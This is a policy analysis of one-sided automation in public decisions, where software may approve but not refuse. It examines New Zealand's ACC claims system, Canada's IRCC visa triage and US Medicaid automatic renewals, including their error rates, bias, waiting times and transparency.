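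### How much work the software took over

In its first week, the software accepted 60 percent of 33,000 claims, according to RNZ's *ACC jobs could be at risk with new automatic system* (2018). According to two internal reviews that ACC (2022) released after an information request, ACC had set the software to accept about 70 percent of non-specialist claims, but this left staff with so many claims that they came under considerable pressure. The automatic decisions seemed accurate, so ACC lowered the score required for automatic acceptance after four weeks and again in early 2019, which brought the share to 90 percent. During the Covid-19 lockdown, ACC raised the target to 95 percent because it was worried about staffing. The target later fell to 93 percent but was back at 95 percent by December 2020.

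So ACC accepted weaker claims partly because it lacked staff to read them, although it had evidence that few of the automatic approvals were wrong. The 2020 review noted an "appetite" for sending fewer claims to staff but advised against lowering the score any further. The alternative was to accept more complex claims automatically, which risked letting through more of the expensive ones.

The 95 percent figure also overstates how much work the software does alone, because staff still have to prepare many claims before it can decide on them. In 2019, about 60 percent of all claims went from the provider to a decision with no human involvement, and in late 2020 about 65 percent did. ACC does not appear to have published a later figure.

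After the change, the average time to approve a simple claim fell only slightly, from about 14 hours to 12.5, although the share of claims approved within an hour rose from under 20 percent to 65 percent. If both figures describe the same claims, the remaining 35 percent must have taken about 34 hours or more on average. The reviews give no separate times for referred claims, so it is impossible to tell whether these claims had always been slow or staff began taking longer over them. Before the launch, ACC expected a referral to add only a day or so and to have little effect on anyone's recovery.

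The effect on jobs is also unclear. In October 2018 ACC's chief operating officer, Mike Tully, said no offices would close but did not rule out job cuts. ACC had said automation would free staff to focus on complex and sensitive claims, but its reviews contain no staff numbers that would show whether it did.

### Checks on approvals but not on refusals

Each week ACC staff check about 650 of the claims the software has accepted. They pass any doubtful ones to the cover assessors, and ACC records a mistake for each claim the assessors decline. By October 2019 ACC had checked 37,000 claims and found 7 mistakes, or 0.02 percent. At that rate, the 1.18 million claims it automated in the first year would include about 220 that were wrongly accepted. ACC planned to rebuild the models if it found more than 30 mistakes in 20,000 checks, and the highest count so far was 5.

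In most of the mistakes, the accident could not have caused the injury, but the software had no way to detect this. A similar problem had come up in testing, when the model accepted injuries that involved no outside force, and ACC added "yawn" to the list of words that count against a claim.

The 0.02 percent figure probably underestimates how often ACC accepts an injury that the scheme doesn't cover. In tests before the launch, ACC found that it had eventually declined 409 (0.35 percent) of the 115,558 diagnoses that the model would have accepted at the 90 percent setting. Most of those refusals followed new information, such as a changed diagnosis, so someone who checks a claim soon after it arrives would miss them.

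The same tests give some evidence of how often staff wrongly decline claims. An expert re-examined 329 past claims that ACC had declined but the model would have accepted. The expert set aside 200, many of which lacked a signature or had some other fault that the rules would catch before the claims reached the model. Of the remaining 129, ACC had been right to decline 119 and should have accepted 10, so staff were wrong in 8 percent of these cases. The rate among all refusals may be lower, because this sample included only claims that the model would have accepted.

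ACC's reviews contain no such figure for the period since the launch, because the weekly checks cover only approvals. The overall decline rate can't replace it. NZ Doctor's *ACC’s automated claims nearing 2 million a year* put the rate at just under 2.4 percent under the new system, but ACC's documents imply anything from about 2.5 to 4 percent before the launch, depending on which claims are counted.

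### Results for Māori and Pacific claimants

ACC left ethnicity and gender out of the models, tested whether other facts about a claim could stand in for them, and found no correlation. It had historically accepted 97.6 percent of claims from both European and Pacific people and 97.0 percent of claims from Māori. ACC called these differences minor, but a Māori claimant was a quarter more likely to be turned down than a European one (3.0 percent against 2.4 percent). The comparison doesn't account for the type of injury, which could explain some or all of the gap. When ACC ran the model on claims held back for testing, the acceptance rates were 97.5 percent for Māori, 97.7 percent for Europeans and 98.1 percent for Pacific people.

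After the launch, the software accepted around 90 percent of non-specialist claims from each ethnic group. The rate was 92 percent for Asian claimants, apparently because they made fewer claims for conditions that ACC usually declines, such as hernias and sunburn. The 2020 review also found no significant difference by ethnicity or gender.

These results are reassuring about the software, but they do not cover staff review, where claims can be refused. ACC gave no separate figures for Māori or Pacific claimants in the text of either review. It also did not report how often staff declined referred claims from each group or how long those claimants waited. As the worked example showed, a group can do worse in the queue even when the overall figures improve.

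Age has less influence on the score than any other input. Children under 10 score highest and 20-year-olds lowest. ACC found that many of the claims it had declined from people aged 18 to 24 involved self-harm, alcohol or poisoning, which the scheme does not generally cover.

### Outside criticism and later uses of software

The best-known independent assessment from this period is *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (2019), a University of Otago report by Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues. RNZ's *Govt algorithm use growing, regulation needed* (2019) noted that 14 state agencies, including ACC, were using 32 documented algorithms, and that the researchers wanted an independent regulator. Newshub's *Are we letting computers make too many big decisions?* (2019) reported that the researchers also found little transparency about how accurate government algorithms were.

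That criticism is only partly fair to ACC's cover system. ACC released detailed test results in 2018, but it didn't release figures on how the system performed with real claims until 2022, in response to the information request. It refused to provide all the rules and frameworks for its claims models at that time, saying there were too many documents to collate, and released a selection.

After ACC grants cover, other models predict whether someone will need weekly payments or rehabilitation, and for how long. If the predicted need is low, the person gets no case manager until they or their doctor asks for help. ACC also cut every predicted recovery time by 5 percent to encourage faster returns to work, and the shortened times help determine which team handles the case. The ban on automatic declines does not apply to these models, which do not refuse claims but can affect how much help someone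 receives.

Otago researchers had complained that details of how an earlier tool of this kind worked were "somewhat sketchy", according to Scoop's *ACC’s computer-aided decision-making questioned by Otago experts*. More recently, Warren Forster, who represents claimants, has criticised ACC's plans to use AI on existing claims. He argues in Insurance Business' *ACC's use of AI for claimants draws advocate concern* that the proposals are about moving people off the scheme rather than rehabilitating them. That dispute concerns when support ends, which the 2018 system did not decide.

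### What happens when ACC misses a deadline

New Zealand also has a legal safeguard against delay, which is much older than the software. The Act gives ACC 21 days to decide an ordinary claim. If ACC needs more information, it can take longer, but it must decide within four months of receiving the claim. For complicated claims, such as those for treatment injuries, the limit is two months. ACC can extend this to up to nine months, but part of the extension requires the claimant's agreement.

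If ACC misses the deadline, section 58 of the Act treats the claimant as having cover. ACC's *Cover decision timeframes policy* calls this "deemed cover". Similarly, anyone who asks for a review of ACC's decision wins automatically if nobody sets a hearing date within three months, provided they did not contribute to the delay. They can still receive only what the Act allows. Under these rules, a staff shortage like the one in Missouri's food assistance office would help the claimant if it delayed a decision.

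However, ACC can avoid deemed cover by declining the claim before time runs out, and it increasingly does. Figures from ACC (2026) show how many claims it declined with the recorded reason "Cover Timeframes Expired":

| Year of claim | Claims declined for this reason |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 478 |
| 2018 | 2,227 |
| 2020 | 2,825 |
| 2022 | 4,536 |
| 2024 | 6,791 |
| 2025 | 9,136 |

ACC introduced this reason in 2016, so some of the early growth may come from staff getting used to it. The number for 2025 could still rise, because some of that year's claims had not reached their final deadline when ACC extracted the data in March 2026. The current number is less than half a percent of the roughly two million claims ACC has typically received in a year.

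ACC explains that it may be waiting for medical notes or an assessment, or that the claimant may have stopped responding. It tells the claimant that it has declined the claim but is still investigating, and it reconsiders if new information arrives. ACC instructs staff in *Decline Claim* to keep such a claim in their own queue. Some of these claimants may therefore have received cover later, but ACC has not said how many.

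ACC also argues that a formal refusal benefits claimants because it gives them the right to a review. That would be a good argument if claimants got nothing when ACC failed to respond, but in New Zealand they would have been covered. After a refusal, they have three months to apply for a review, and the refusal stays in force while they wait. People issue these refusals, so the ban on automatic declines does not prevent them. Parliament could stop ACC from declining a claim solely because time has run out, but ACC would then have to cover people who never sent the evidence it needed.

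## Canada's visa and permit applications: software that approves eligibility but cannot refuse

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) lets software approve part of a visa application but leaves every refusal to an officer. A visa isn't a benefit in the usual sense, but the applicant, like a benefit claimant, asks the state for something, has to meet legal conditions, and suffers if an official wrongly refuses, perhaps by missing a birth or losing a job offer. IRCC has published an unusual amount about its tools. Its visa system is a harder test of automating only approvals than New Zealand's accident scheme, where staff already accepted nearly every claim before the software arrived. Canada refused 51 percent of visitor-visa applications in the first eight months of 2025, according to IRCC's *Management of Expired and Cancelled Visas* (2025).

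### How the department decides a visitor visa

An applicant has to pass two tests, eligibility and admissibility. Eligibility covers the conditions of the visa, such as having enough money for the trip and being likely to leave Canada afterwards. Admissibility covers security and criminal record. For visitor visas, the software can find an applicant eligible, but it cannot find them ineligible or decide admissibility.

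IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains the process using the example of the visitor record, which lets people already in Canada stay longer. The tool first picks out applications that may not need a full review, then sorts those into routine and complex. It approves eligibility for the routine ones and sends them to an officer, who does the background checks, makes the final decision and can overturn the tool's approval. Officers review all the other applications in full.

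Visitor visas follow the same pattern. Routine applications include those from certain people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years. If a retired teacher in Delhi visited her son in Toronto in 2023 and applies to go again, the software may approve her eligibility straight away. Her neighbour, who has the same savings and a daughter in Toronto but has never left India, is more likely to need a full review.

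The rules come in two sets. *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, an account by Meurrens Law based partly on government records released on request, describes those used for applications from China. The department's Beijing office wrote the first set, called officer rules, using statistics, industry trends and historical data. The department then created the second set, called model rules, by running statistical software on past applications to find combinations of facts that reliably led to the same decision.

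The model is a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of either-or questions until each one reaches an endpoint. If officers approved nearly everyone who reached an endpoint in the past, the department can treat new applicants who reach it as routine. IRCC says that lawyers, policy experts, migration officers and data analysts review the rules before use, and that the system can't adopt new ones on its own.

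IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two programmes in which software can approve eligibility and admissibility and grant the final approval, using only rules that officers wrote. They are the electronic travel authorization, which most visa-exempt visitors need before they fly to Canada, and an emergency travel scheme for Ukrainians. A visitor visa, by contrast, always needs an officer's signature. When private groups sponsor refugees, software may approve the sponsor's part of the application, but an officer assesses the refugee.

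IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, notes that the immigration statute allows automated systems to make decisions. The ban on automatic refusals therefore appears to be the department's own policy, which a later government could change without Parliament's approval.

### From two countries to most of the visa system

The department tried the approach on Chinese applications in 2017 and adopted it for online applications from China and India in 2018. *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) describes a third system, in place by 2020, for Indian applications submitted through a visa application centre. The models had sorted more than a million applications by January 2022, when the department extended them to all visitor visa applications from abroad.

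| Start | Applications | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Online visitor visas from China and India | Officers and past decisions |
| Spring 2021 | Spouses and partners already in Canada | Officers and past decisions |
| January 2022 | All overseas visitor visas | Officers and past decisions |
| October 2022 | Visitor records | Officers and past decisions |
| Late 2023 | International Experience Canada work permits | Officers only |
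| May 2024 | Spouses and partners abroad | Officers and past decisions |

IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) describes a similar tool for work-permit extensions and permits for foreign graduates of Canadian colleges, which also uses only rules written by officers. In November 2025, the Open Government Portal published an assessment of a model for study-permit extensions. For other study permits, the department lists only a tool that assigns files to officers and makes no decisions.

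### What "87 percent faster" measures

When the department extended the visitor-visa tool in January 2022, it announced that the system could assess routine files 87 percent faster. IRCC (2022) also called the technology a way to manage rising numbers of applications. Two months later, IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, limited the 87 percent figure to the eligibility step for simple files.

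The figure therefore leaves out the admissibility check, the time a file spends waiting for an officer, and all non-routine applications. Neither document gives the share of files that are routine, which is needed to calculate the total saving. Suppose half of all files are routine, and assessing eligibility takes half of an officer's time on each. If "87 percent faster" means 87 percent less time, the department would save at most 22 percent of its officers' time, and probably less, since routine files tend to take less time than others.

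Applicants care more about the total wait than about the minutes an officer spends on their file. The Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* compared total processing times in October 2023 for a similar tool used in permanent-residence applications. Applications that the tool had passed took an average of 7.7 months, while those that officers assessed for eligibility took 9.5 months. Some of this 19 percent difference would probably have existed without the tool, because simple applications tend to move faster anyway.

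The averages may also understate the gap. The department had finished 67 percent of the applications that the tool passed but only 51 percent of the others. If the averages cover only finished applications, they leave out more long waits from the manual group than from the group the tool passed.

The department had intended the tool to shorten everyone's wait, but the auditors found that the department had neither checked whether this happened nor moved staff to the manual files to keep the waits similar. Shortening everyone's wait is also harder for permanent residence than for most benefits, because the government sets the number of people it will admit each year. Officers therefore finish a fixed number of applications, and if they finish some sooner, others must wait longer. In the family programmes in 2022, the department finished more than 21,000 applications within six months of receiving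 them while at least 25,000 older ones were still waiting, according to the Auditor General of Canada. The auditors didn't attribute this to the tool, and the department, in its own analysis, blamed pressure to meet admission targets.

Staffing made the waits more uneven. The office in Dar es Salaam had about as many staff as the one in Rome but five times the assigned workload. When a file needs an officer, the wait depends on how busy the office is, so faster automatic approval elsewhere does little for a refugee in Tanzania unless the department also moves officers to that office or files out of it.

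### The department's assessments of its own tools

Canada's federal government requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or recommend decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire whose scored answers place each tool at one of four impact levels. The immigration department had published seven assessments by December 2023, according to IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023). The department rated its visitor-visa tool level 2 (moderate).

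*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines that assessment, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it. Only nine of the risk questions ask for a long answer. The department reported that it had tested for bias, kept records of changes and consulted outsiders, though much of the supporting material isn't public. The department also judged that the tool had little to no effect on people's rights and freedoms, partly because it makes only positive decisions. This fairly describes what the software does by itself, but it leaves out how the tool might affect the people it doesn't approve.

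The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the visitor-visa model in 2018. It approved of the decision tree because people can follow how it reaches a result, and it suggested trying more complex methods, which the department declined because they would be harder to explain. The review mostly covered how the department built the model, with little on how officers decide the remaining applications. It also predates the federal directive on automated decisions and doesn't cover all of its requirements, as IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges. At the time of the review, the department used the method only for China and India.

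The fairness analysis for International Experience Canada contains much more data. This programme gives work permits to people aged 18 to 35 from countries that have youth exchange agreements with Canada. Its tool uses rules written entirely by officers. The tool puts routine applications in "Tier 1", where it approves eligibility, and the rest in "Tier 2", where an officer assesses eligibility.

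IRCC's *Gender-Based Analysis Plus* describes a test of the tool on 21,411 open applications from 2023. The tool put about a third of them in Tier 1, including 30 percent of those from women and 35 percent of those from men. The department found no obvious single cause for the difference, but suggested that more women may have applied to work with children or old people, which requires extra checks. When it ran the tool on applications from 2019 and 2022, the difference almost disappeared.

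Nationality made far more difference. The tool approved eligibility for 52 percent of Chileans and 37 percent of French applicants, but for nobody from South Korea or Taiwan, because those applicants need a medical exam that an officer has to process. The department concluded that the exchange agreements and its existing requirements, not the tool, caused these differences. That seems right about the cause, but Korean applicants still miss out on the faster route. The department could use the time it saves to put more staff on their files.

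The analysis also includes figures on approvals and refusals, which look like a comparison of results before and after the tool. In fact, officers had made all of these decisions without it. The department took finished applications from 2019 and 2022 and worked out which tier the tool would have chosen for each:

| Year | Tier | Approved | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Tier 1 | 37,197 | 0 | 0% |
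| 2019 | Tier 2 | 34,653 | 8,289 | 19% |
| 2022 | Tier 1 | 34,227 | 5 | 0.01% |
| 2022 | Tier 2 | 31,748 | 4,753 | 13% |

These figures are good evidence that the tool rarely approves anyone an officer would have refused. The test can't show whether the officers' decisions were right, or how officers treat Tier 2 applications now that the tool has separated them. The department noted the high approval rate in Tier 2 and suggested that a later version could approve more of those applicants automatically. The department seems to have checked the figures carelessly, since the totals given for 2019 are those for 2022.

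### Whether officers treat a referral as a reason to refuse

An officer who receives a visitor-visa file can tell whether the software has approved the applicant's eligibility, because the officer needs to know whether to assess it. But Das and colleagues report that, according to the department's impact assessment, officers don't know the system's rules and receive no information about its analysis. Withholding this information guards against automation bias, as hiding the scores does in New Zealand.

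The work-permit tool seems to reveal more, because the department planned to give its decision-makers a spreadsheet showing each application's tier beside the applicant's details. That may do little harm here. Tier 2 contains every South Korean and everyone with a specific job offer, so an officer who knows this has little reason to see it as a warning. "High risk" would be a more damaging label, and Meurrens Law reports that Canada's early system for visa applications from China sorted them into low, medium and high risk.

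IRCC says it trains its officers that an application the tool has not approved should not necessarily be refused. It also points out that officers approve most of the visitor-record applications the tool leaves to them. The same can't be true of visitor visas at recent refusal rates, because the department approved 49 percent of them in the first eight months of 2025. Applications that the software passed were surely approved more often than average, so officers must have approved fewer than 49 percent of the rest. If the software had passed a quarter of all applications and officers had approved all of those, they would have refused 68 percent of the others.

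So officers learn in training that a referral is not a reason to refuse, but then refuse most of the referred applications they see. This could make them harsher, as the worked example showed, but a high refusal rate doesn't prove that it has. The referred applications may be weaker, and the department says it scrutinizes visitor visas closely. An increase in refusals after 2018 or 2022 wouldn't prove it either, because the rules and the mix of applicants could also have changed.

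The work-permit figures suggest a better test. In 2022, before the tool existed, officers refused 13 percent of the applications that it would have put in Tier 2. If they now refused 20 percent of similar applications under the same rules, the sorting would be a likely cause. A stronger test would give officers some referred applications mixed with routine ones, all unlabeled, and compare the refusal rate for those referred applications with the rate for ones handled as usual.

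IRCC told the parliamentary committee that it sends some of the applications the software would approve to officers for a full review, to check that the system works as intended. In its briefing to the committee, IRCC didn't say how many applications go through this check, whether officers can recognise them, or how often officers disagree with the software.

The department took the danger more seriously in another tool. Since 2023 it has used software to look for patterns in cases where officers have confirmed fraud, and to identify new applications that may need more verification. The department does not pass the results directly to the officers who decide applications. A separate step involving people guards against the risk that, in IRCC's words, officers "might refuse an application simply because it was flagged". The software still can't refuse anyone, but it can lead to more checks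 on an applicant.

Lawyers for refused applicants suspect that risk flags influence officers, but they have only limited evidence. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed said that officers look for reasons to refuse once a file has been flagged as high-risk. She cited internal figures suggesting that they spend less than two minutes on each temporary-residence application. If that is accurate, many refusals may involve only nominal review. But she had seen risk indicators mentioned in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases, so either the flags are rarely involved or officers don't record them.

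Another lawyer, Mario Bellissimo, told Daily Hive about a case in which the reasons for a refusal had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application. He thought this raised doubts about whether anyone had reviewed the application properly. The department replied that AI makes no final decisions. The matching timestamp is weak evidence on its own, because an officer could also have read the file first and then entered everything at once.

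Many of the complaints concern Chinook, a separate tool based on Excel. It shows officers information from many applications on one screen and can generate refusal notes. This makes refusals quicker to write, although Chinook doesn't approve or refuse anyone itself. An officer who is already suspicious of referred applications may therefore find it easy to refuse them without reading much.

Court cases have not settled the matter. In *Luk v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), a man from Hong Kong asked the Federal Court to review the refusal of his permit to study baking and pastry arts management. The officer was not satisfied that he would leave Canada after his course. The judge held that using algorithms or AI does not in itself make the process unfair, and HR Insider (2024) places the ruling in a line of similar decisions. In *Mehrara*, a case about Chinook, the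 court gave applicants little right to know about the technology involved. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from Administrative Law Matters, sums up what they are entitled to know as "not much at all".

The courts insist that a person make a real decision. In Khosravi, another Chinook case, the Federal Court stressed that officers should consult the whole file and not rely on the tool's incomplete summary, according to BCF's *Executive Summaries* (2024). This can help an applicant whose refusal ignored an important document. It helps much less when an officer read everything but demanded slightly more proof because the software hadn't approved the file. The written reasons could still look sound, and a court reviewing one refusal at a time can't tell whether officers have become harsher in general. Applicants also have no formal way to challenge the sorting itself.

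### How the models can carry over past bias

A model trained on past approvals predicts what an officer would have decided, not whether the visitor will leave Canada on time, which is what the officer was trying to judge. Nobody can know whether refused applicants would have left on time, because they never travelled. If officers misjudged some groups, the department can't discover the mistake just by checking how well the model matches their decisions.

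Suppose the software approves eligibility only for types of application that officers approved at least 95 percent of the time. Officers approved 97 percent of applicants from one country and 90 percent from another, although both groups were equally well qualified. The software can distinguish the groups by nationality, or by something related to it such as travel history. It approves everyone in the first group, while everyone in the second still goes to an officer. Refusals on eligibility fall from 3 percent to none in the first group but stay at 10 percent in the second. The software has refused nobody, but the gap in refusal rates has grown from 7 percentage points to 10.

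The department can then train the next version of the model on these results. The National Research Council's review endorsed retraining every three months, so new decisions can affect the model quickly. If officers also become harsher towards referred applicants, the second group's approval rate will fall further below the level needed for automatic approval.

Approving previous visitors faster can have the same effect. Someone wrongly refused in 2019 may have no earlier visit to cite in 2026. The rule is still reasonable, because a previous visit is real evidence of how a person behaves, but it carries the effects of every earlier approval or refusal into later applications.

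Decision trees make some of this easier to catch, because a reviewer can read each rule and remove one that relies on an unfair distinction. But a rule can look harmless and still exclude one nationality far more than another, so the department also has to compare results between groups. Das and colleagues found that the department's assessment of the visitor-visa tool covered bias testing for gender but included little about nationality or wealth. In permanent residence, according to the Auditor General of Canada, the department had not tracked processing times by citizenship and did not collect the information it would need to detect racial disparities.

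Officers' past decisions may themselves be biased. New Canadian Media reports that in 2022 a parliamentary committee examined why so few French-speaking Africans received study permits, after their approval rate had fallen as low as 27 percent, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. By 2023 the rate was 34 percent, compared with 38 percent for English-speaking Africans. These figures make it risky to treat officers' past approvals as a neutral standard, though they don't show that the visitor-visa models are biased, because study permits are a separate programme where the software only assigns files. No comparable independent review has examined whether the triage models produce uneven results.

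### What applicants can work out for themselves

Das and colleagues also studied how applicants see the process. They compared the department's impact assessment and the National Research Council's review with 3,227 posts that they collected in September 2025 from five Reddit communities about Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts by topic into 42 clusters. The researchers read the three clusters specifically about visitor visas, which contained about 5 percent of the posts, or roughly 160.

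In one cluster, about refusals, a user described a friend who wanted to change planes in Canada, with a layover of about four hours, and reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stop. The officer refused him partly because his finances were insufficient for the purpose of his travel. The user asked whether the money was "not enough", and others in such discussions suggested evidence such as property records or a letter from an employer. These people had a reason for the refusal but couldn't tell what would have changed the result.

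Another cluster was about waiting. Applicants compared the official processing time with how long others had waited. One user said the official time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her when she gave birth in November. The department had already refused them once, and she didn't know whether to apply again immediately or wait until the following year. In the last cluster, people discussed when and how to apply. An Afghan man living in Kuwait asked whether to apply with his wife and children or alone.

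Das and colleagues draw three contrasts from this material. Officials and auditors can inspect the system's logic, while applicants have to guess at it. The documents treat the process as uniform, but applicants believe that their nationality and choice of visa office affect their chances. The department classes the effects as moderate and reversible, although a visa that arrives after a wedding or a birth is of little use. The researchers argue that official assessments should consider all three.

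The argument about waiting is the most convincing because it depends on how delays affect people, which the posts show directly. The evidence on nationality is weaker. People who post on Reddit aren't typical applicants, and those with a refusal or a long delay have more reason to post. None of them could know whether the software had handled their application, so their beliefs don't show that the tool treats countries differently. Many of their complaints would also apply to a system run entirely by people, since an officer could write a vague refusal letter before 2018 too.

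The researchers also suggest that applicants' guesswork can lengthen the queue. If applicants hear that a certain bank balance or wording succeeds, some will tailor their applications to match or misrepresent their circumstances, and officers will have to spend longer checking them. People in unusual situations also find less advice, because they have fewer similar applicants to learn from.

### Why the rules are secret

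IRCC says it keeps its approval rules secret to prevent fraud and to protect the immigration system and the safety of Canadians. This is a serious reason, since applicants who knew the rules could copy the answers that lead to automatic approval. The officer who checks admissibility might notice copied answers, but looking for them isn't the officer's job.

Critics object that secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes and unfair rules. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer, argues that when the process isn't understood, courts are less able to judge whether it was fair and whether the decision was reasonable. *Fair Process* (Tao, 2025) recommends writing procedural protections into the immigration statute, so that applicants don't have to rely on a court to put things right afterwards. Applicants can ask for their notes and for reconsideration, but according to Yameena Ansari, another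 lawyer quoted by New Canadian Media, the records they can obtain have no simple notation showing whether automated triage played a part.

The risk of fraud from publishing a rule depends on the rule. An applicant can borrow money to raise a bank balance for a month, so publishing a precise threshold would invite abuse. A previous Canadian visa is much harder to fake because the department holds the record. The department has already announced that it uses previous approvals. It has also disclosed several of the rules for International Experience Canada, including one that sends applications with more than six months of past travel to an officer. New Zealand's accident scheme went further and published the kinds of facts its model uses, along with detailed test results.

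The department could also answer much of the criticism without publishing any rules. It could release, for each nationality, the share of applications that the software approves, the share of the remaining applications that officers refuse, and the average wait in each group. It could also report how often officers disagree with the software when they review its approvals in full. These figures would help fraudsters very little and would let outsiders see whether officers' refusals had changed since the software began choosing which applications they review.

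## Medicaid renewals: automatic for some, paperwork for the rest

US states may renew someone's Medicaid using records they already hold, but they may not end it just because those records are inconclusive. This resembles one-sided automation, except that when a state agency can't renew coverage automatically, it usually sends the enrollee a form, whereas New Zealand and Canada pass unapproved files to an official. Millions of people have lost coverage because the agency didn't get the form back, without anyone judging whether they still qualified.

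The federal government and the states share Medicaid's cost, and the states run it under rules from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). About 82.4 million people had Medicaid in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CMS's *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026). Because incomes and families change, states have until now usually checked once a year that each person is still eligible.

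### From data check to termination

The state first attempts an ex parte renewal, which means it tries to decide without asking the enrollee for anything. CustomsMobile's *Periodic renewal of Medicaid eligibility* reproduces the federal regulation that requires this step. Suppose Dora Pell has Medicaid and has found a part-time job. When her renewal comes due, the state checks her case file and databases such as wage records. If these show that she still qualifies, the state must renew her coverage and tell her the basis for its decision. She has to correct any mistakes but doesn't otherwise need to sign or return anything.

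If Dora instead makes deliveries for an app that doesn't report her earnings to the state, the check may find nothing. The state must then send her a form prefilled with the information it has, and give her at least 30 days to complete, sign and return it. It can't require an interview. If she returns the form, the state verifies her answers and decides. Before it finds her ineligible, it must consider every other ground on which she might qualify, such as a disability. CMS's *Implementation of “Eligibility Redeterminations”* (2026), a letter to state Medicaid directors, adds that the state must give her at least 10 days' notice before it ends her coverage, and that she can ask for a hearing.

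If Dora doesn't return the form, the state can end her coverage for that reason alone, which is called a procedural disenrolment. She then has 90 days to return it and have the state reconsider without a new application, though she may put off treatment in the meantime.

CMS had to reissue this regulation in June 2026. It had strengthened the renewal rules two years earlier, but Congress suspended the changes until October 2034. That left no enforceable federal rule on renewals until CMS brought back the old one. The case for checking data first is fairly strong. In the Federal Register's *Medicaid Program; Streamlining the Medicaid, Children's Health Insurance Program, and Basic Health* (2024), CMS concluded that electronic renewals had kept more eligible people enrolled and reduced work for states and enrollees.

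Problems arise for the people whom the data check doesn't clear. In the worked example, *d* was the share of eligible people in the queue whom reviewers refused. In a Medicaid renewal, it is largely the chance that an eligible person doesn't receive the form, doesn't understand it or returns it late. Better reviewers can't reduce that part of the risk because they never see those files. The default also changes, because Dora's coverage ends if she does nothing. The most important deadline in Medicaid is therefore the enrollee's, whereas New Zealand's accident scheme grants cover when the agency misses a deadline.

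### The reviews of 2023 and 2024

During the pandemic, states kept nearly all Medicaid enrollees covered in return for extra federal money. When that arrangement ended in spring 2023, states had to review everyone on the programme, which officials called the unwinding. More than 25 million people lost coverage and more than 56 million had it renewed, according to *As Medicaid Unwinding Concludes in Most States*, by the health-policy research organisation KFF. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that the Biden administration had predicted about 15 million losses, nearly half of them procedural, and that both predictions proved too low.

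In states with available data, 69 percent of the people who lost coverage did so because they hadn't completed the renewal process, according to a count that Healthcare Dive reported before the reviews had finished. By September 2024, states had renewed 61 percent of those who kept their coverage from data alone and 39 percent through a form, KFF found. If the 69 percent figure held to the end, the reviews came out roughly like this:

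| Outcome | People | Share of completed reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed from data | 34 million | 42% |
| Renewed after returning a form | 22 million | 27% |
| Lost coverage for a procedural reason | 17 million | 21% |
| Lost coverage after the state found them ineligible | 8 million | 10% |

On these estimates, the data check failed to clear about 47 million people, and more than half of them lost coverage. For every person a state judged ineligible, about two others lost coverage without the state judging whether they were eligible.

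The 61 percent figure can overstate how common automatic renewal is, because it leaves out everyone who lost coverage or was still waiting. CMS's *National Summary of Outcomes of Medicaid and CHIP Unwinding-Related Renewals* shows that 7.26 million people were due for renewal in September 2023. States renewed 2.45 million of them from data, which was 63 percent of those renewed but only 34 percent of those due.

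Nobody knows how many of the 17 million were still eligible. Some had surely found a job with health insurance and saw no point in replying. Others had moved, and the form went to their old address. Still others didn't understand what the state wanted. Larry Levitt of KFF told Medical Xpress that before the pandemic, 1 million to 1.5 million people dropped off Medicaid each month, many of whom still qualified but had failed to renew.

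States have a reasonable argument for ending coverage when someone doesn't reply. Otherwise they would keep paying for people who have moved away or no longer qualify, and a caseworker would find the same inconclusive records as the software. Human review would therefore help only if the caseworker tried to reach the person. At 15 minutes each, the 17 million cases would take about 4.25 million hours, or about 2,100 people working full time for a year. That is a lot of staff to hire just as the workload peaks, and many calls would go unanswered, but the hiring isn't impossible when spread over fifty states.

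It would be cheaper to renew more people automatically from data. The share of renewals completed this way ranged from 90 percent or more in Arizona, North Carolina and Rhode Island to 11 percent or less in Pennsylvania and Texas, according to KFF's *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*. Differences between the people enrolled can hardly explain a gap that wide. States can also improve quickly. KFF's *How Did Medicaid Renewal Outcomes Change During the Unwinding?* describes a jump from 57 to 68 percent in the seventh month, after policy changes and federal action against 29 states that had broken the rules for automatic renewal.

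### Children who lost coverage because of a parent's form

Many of those states had systems that checked eligibility by household, although federal rules require a state to check each person separately. If the data couldn't confirm that everyone in a family was eligible, the state sent forms to all of them and ended everyone's coverage if the forms didn't come back. It did this even when it already had enough information to renew some family members, most often the children, as KFF's *Understanding Medicaid Ex Parte Renewals During the Unwinding* explains.

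Suppose a mother and her two children have Medicaid, and wage records put her slightly above the income limit for adults. The limit for children is usually higher, so the same records show that the children still qualify. The system should renew the children and send the mother a form. Instead it sends forms for all three. She knows she earns too much, so she throws the forms away, and her children lose their coverage.

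In August 2023, CMS told states that this broke federal renewal rules and that they must fix it immediately. CMS's *Ensuring Compliance with Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements* (2023) identified children with at least one enrolled adult in the household as the group most commonly affected. (CHIP is for children whose families earn too much for Medicaid.) CBS News reported that 29 states and the District of Columbia had admitted to the problem by 21 September. They had to restore coverage and stop disenrolling affected people for procedural reasons until they could prevent further mistakes.

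Nearly 500,000 people were to regain coverage, according to the American Hospital Association, a figure based on the states' own estimates. Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated more than 100,000, Becker's noted in *HHS*, so those two states accounted for at least two fifths of the total. CMS could not say how many were children, only that it was "a significant number".

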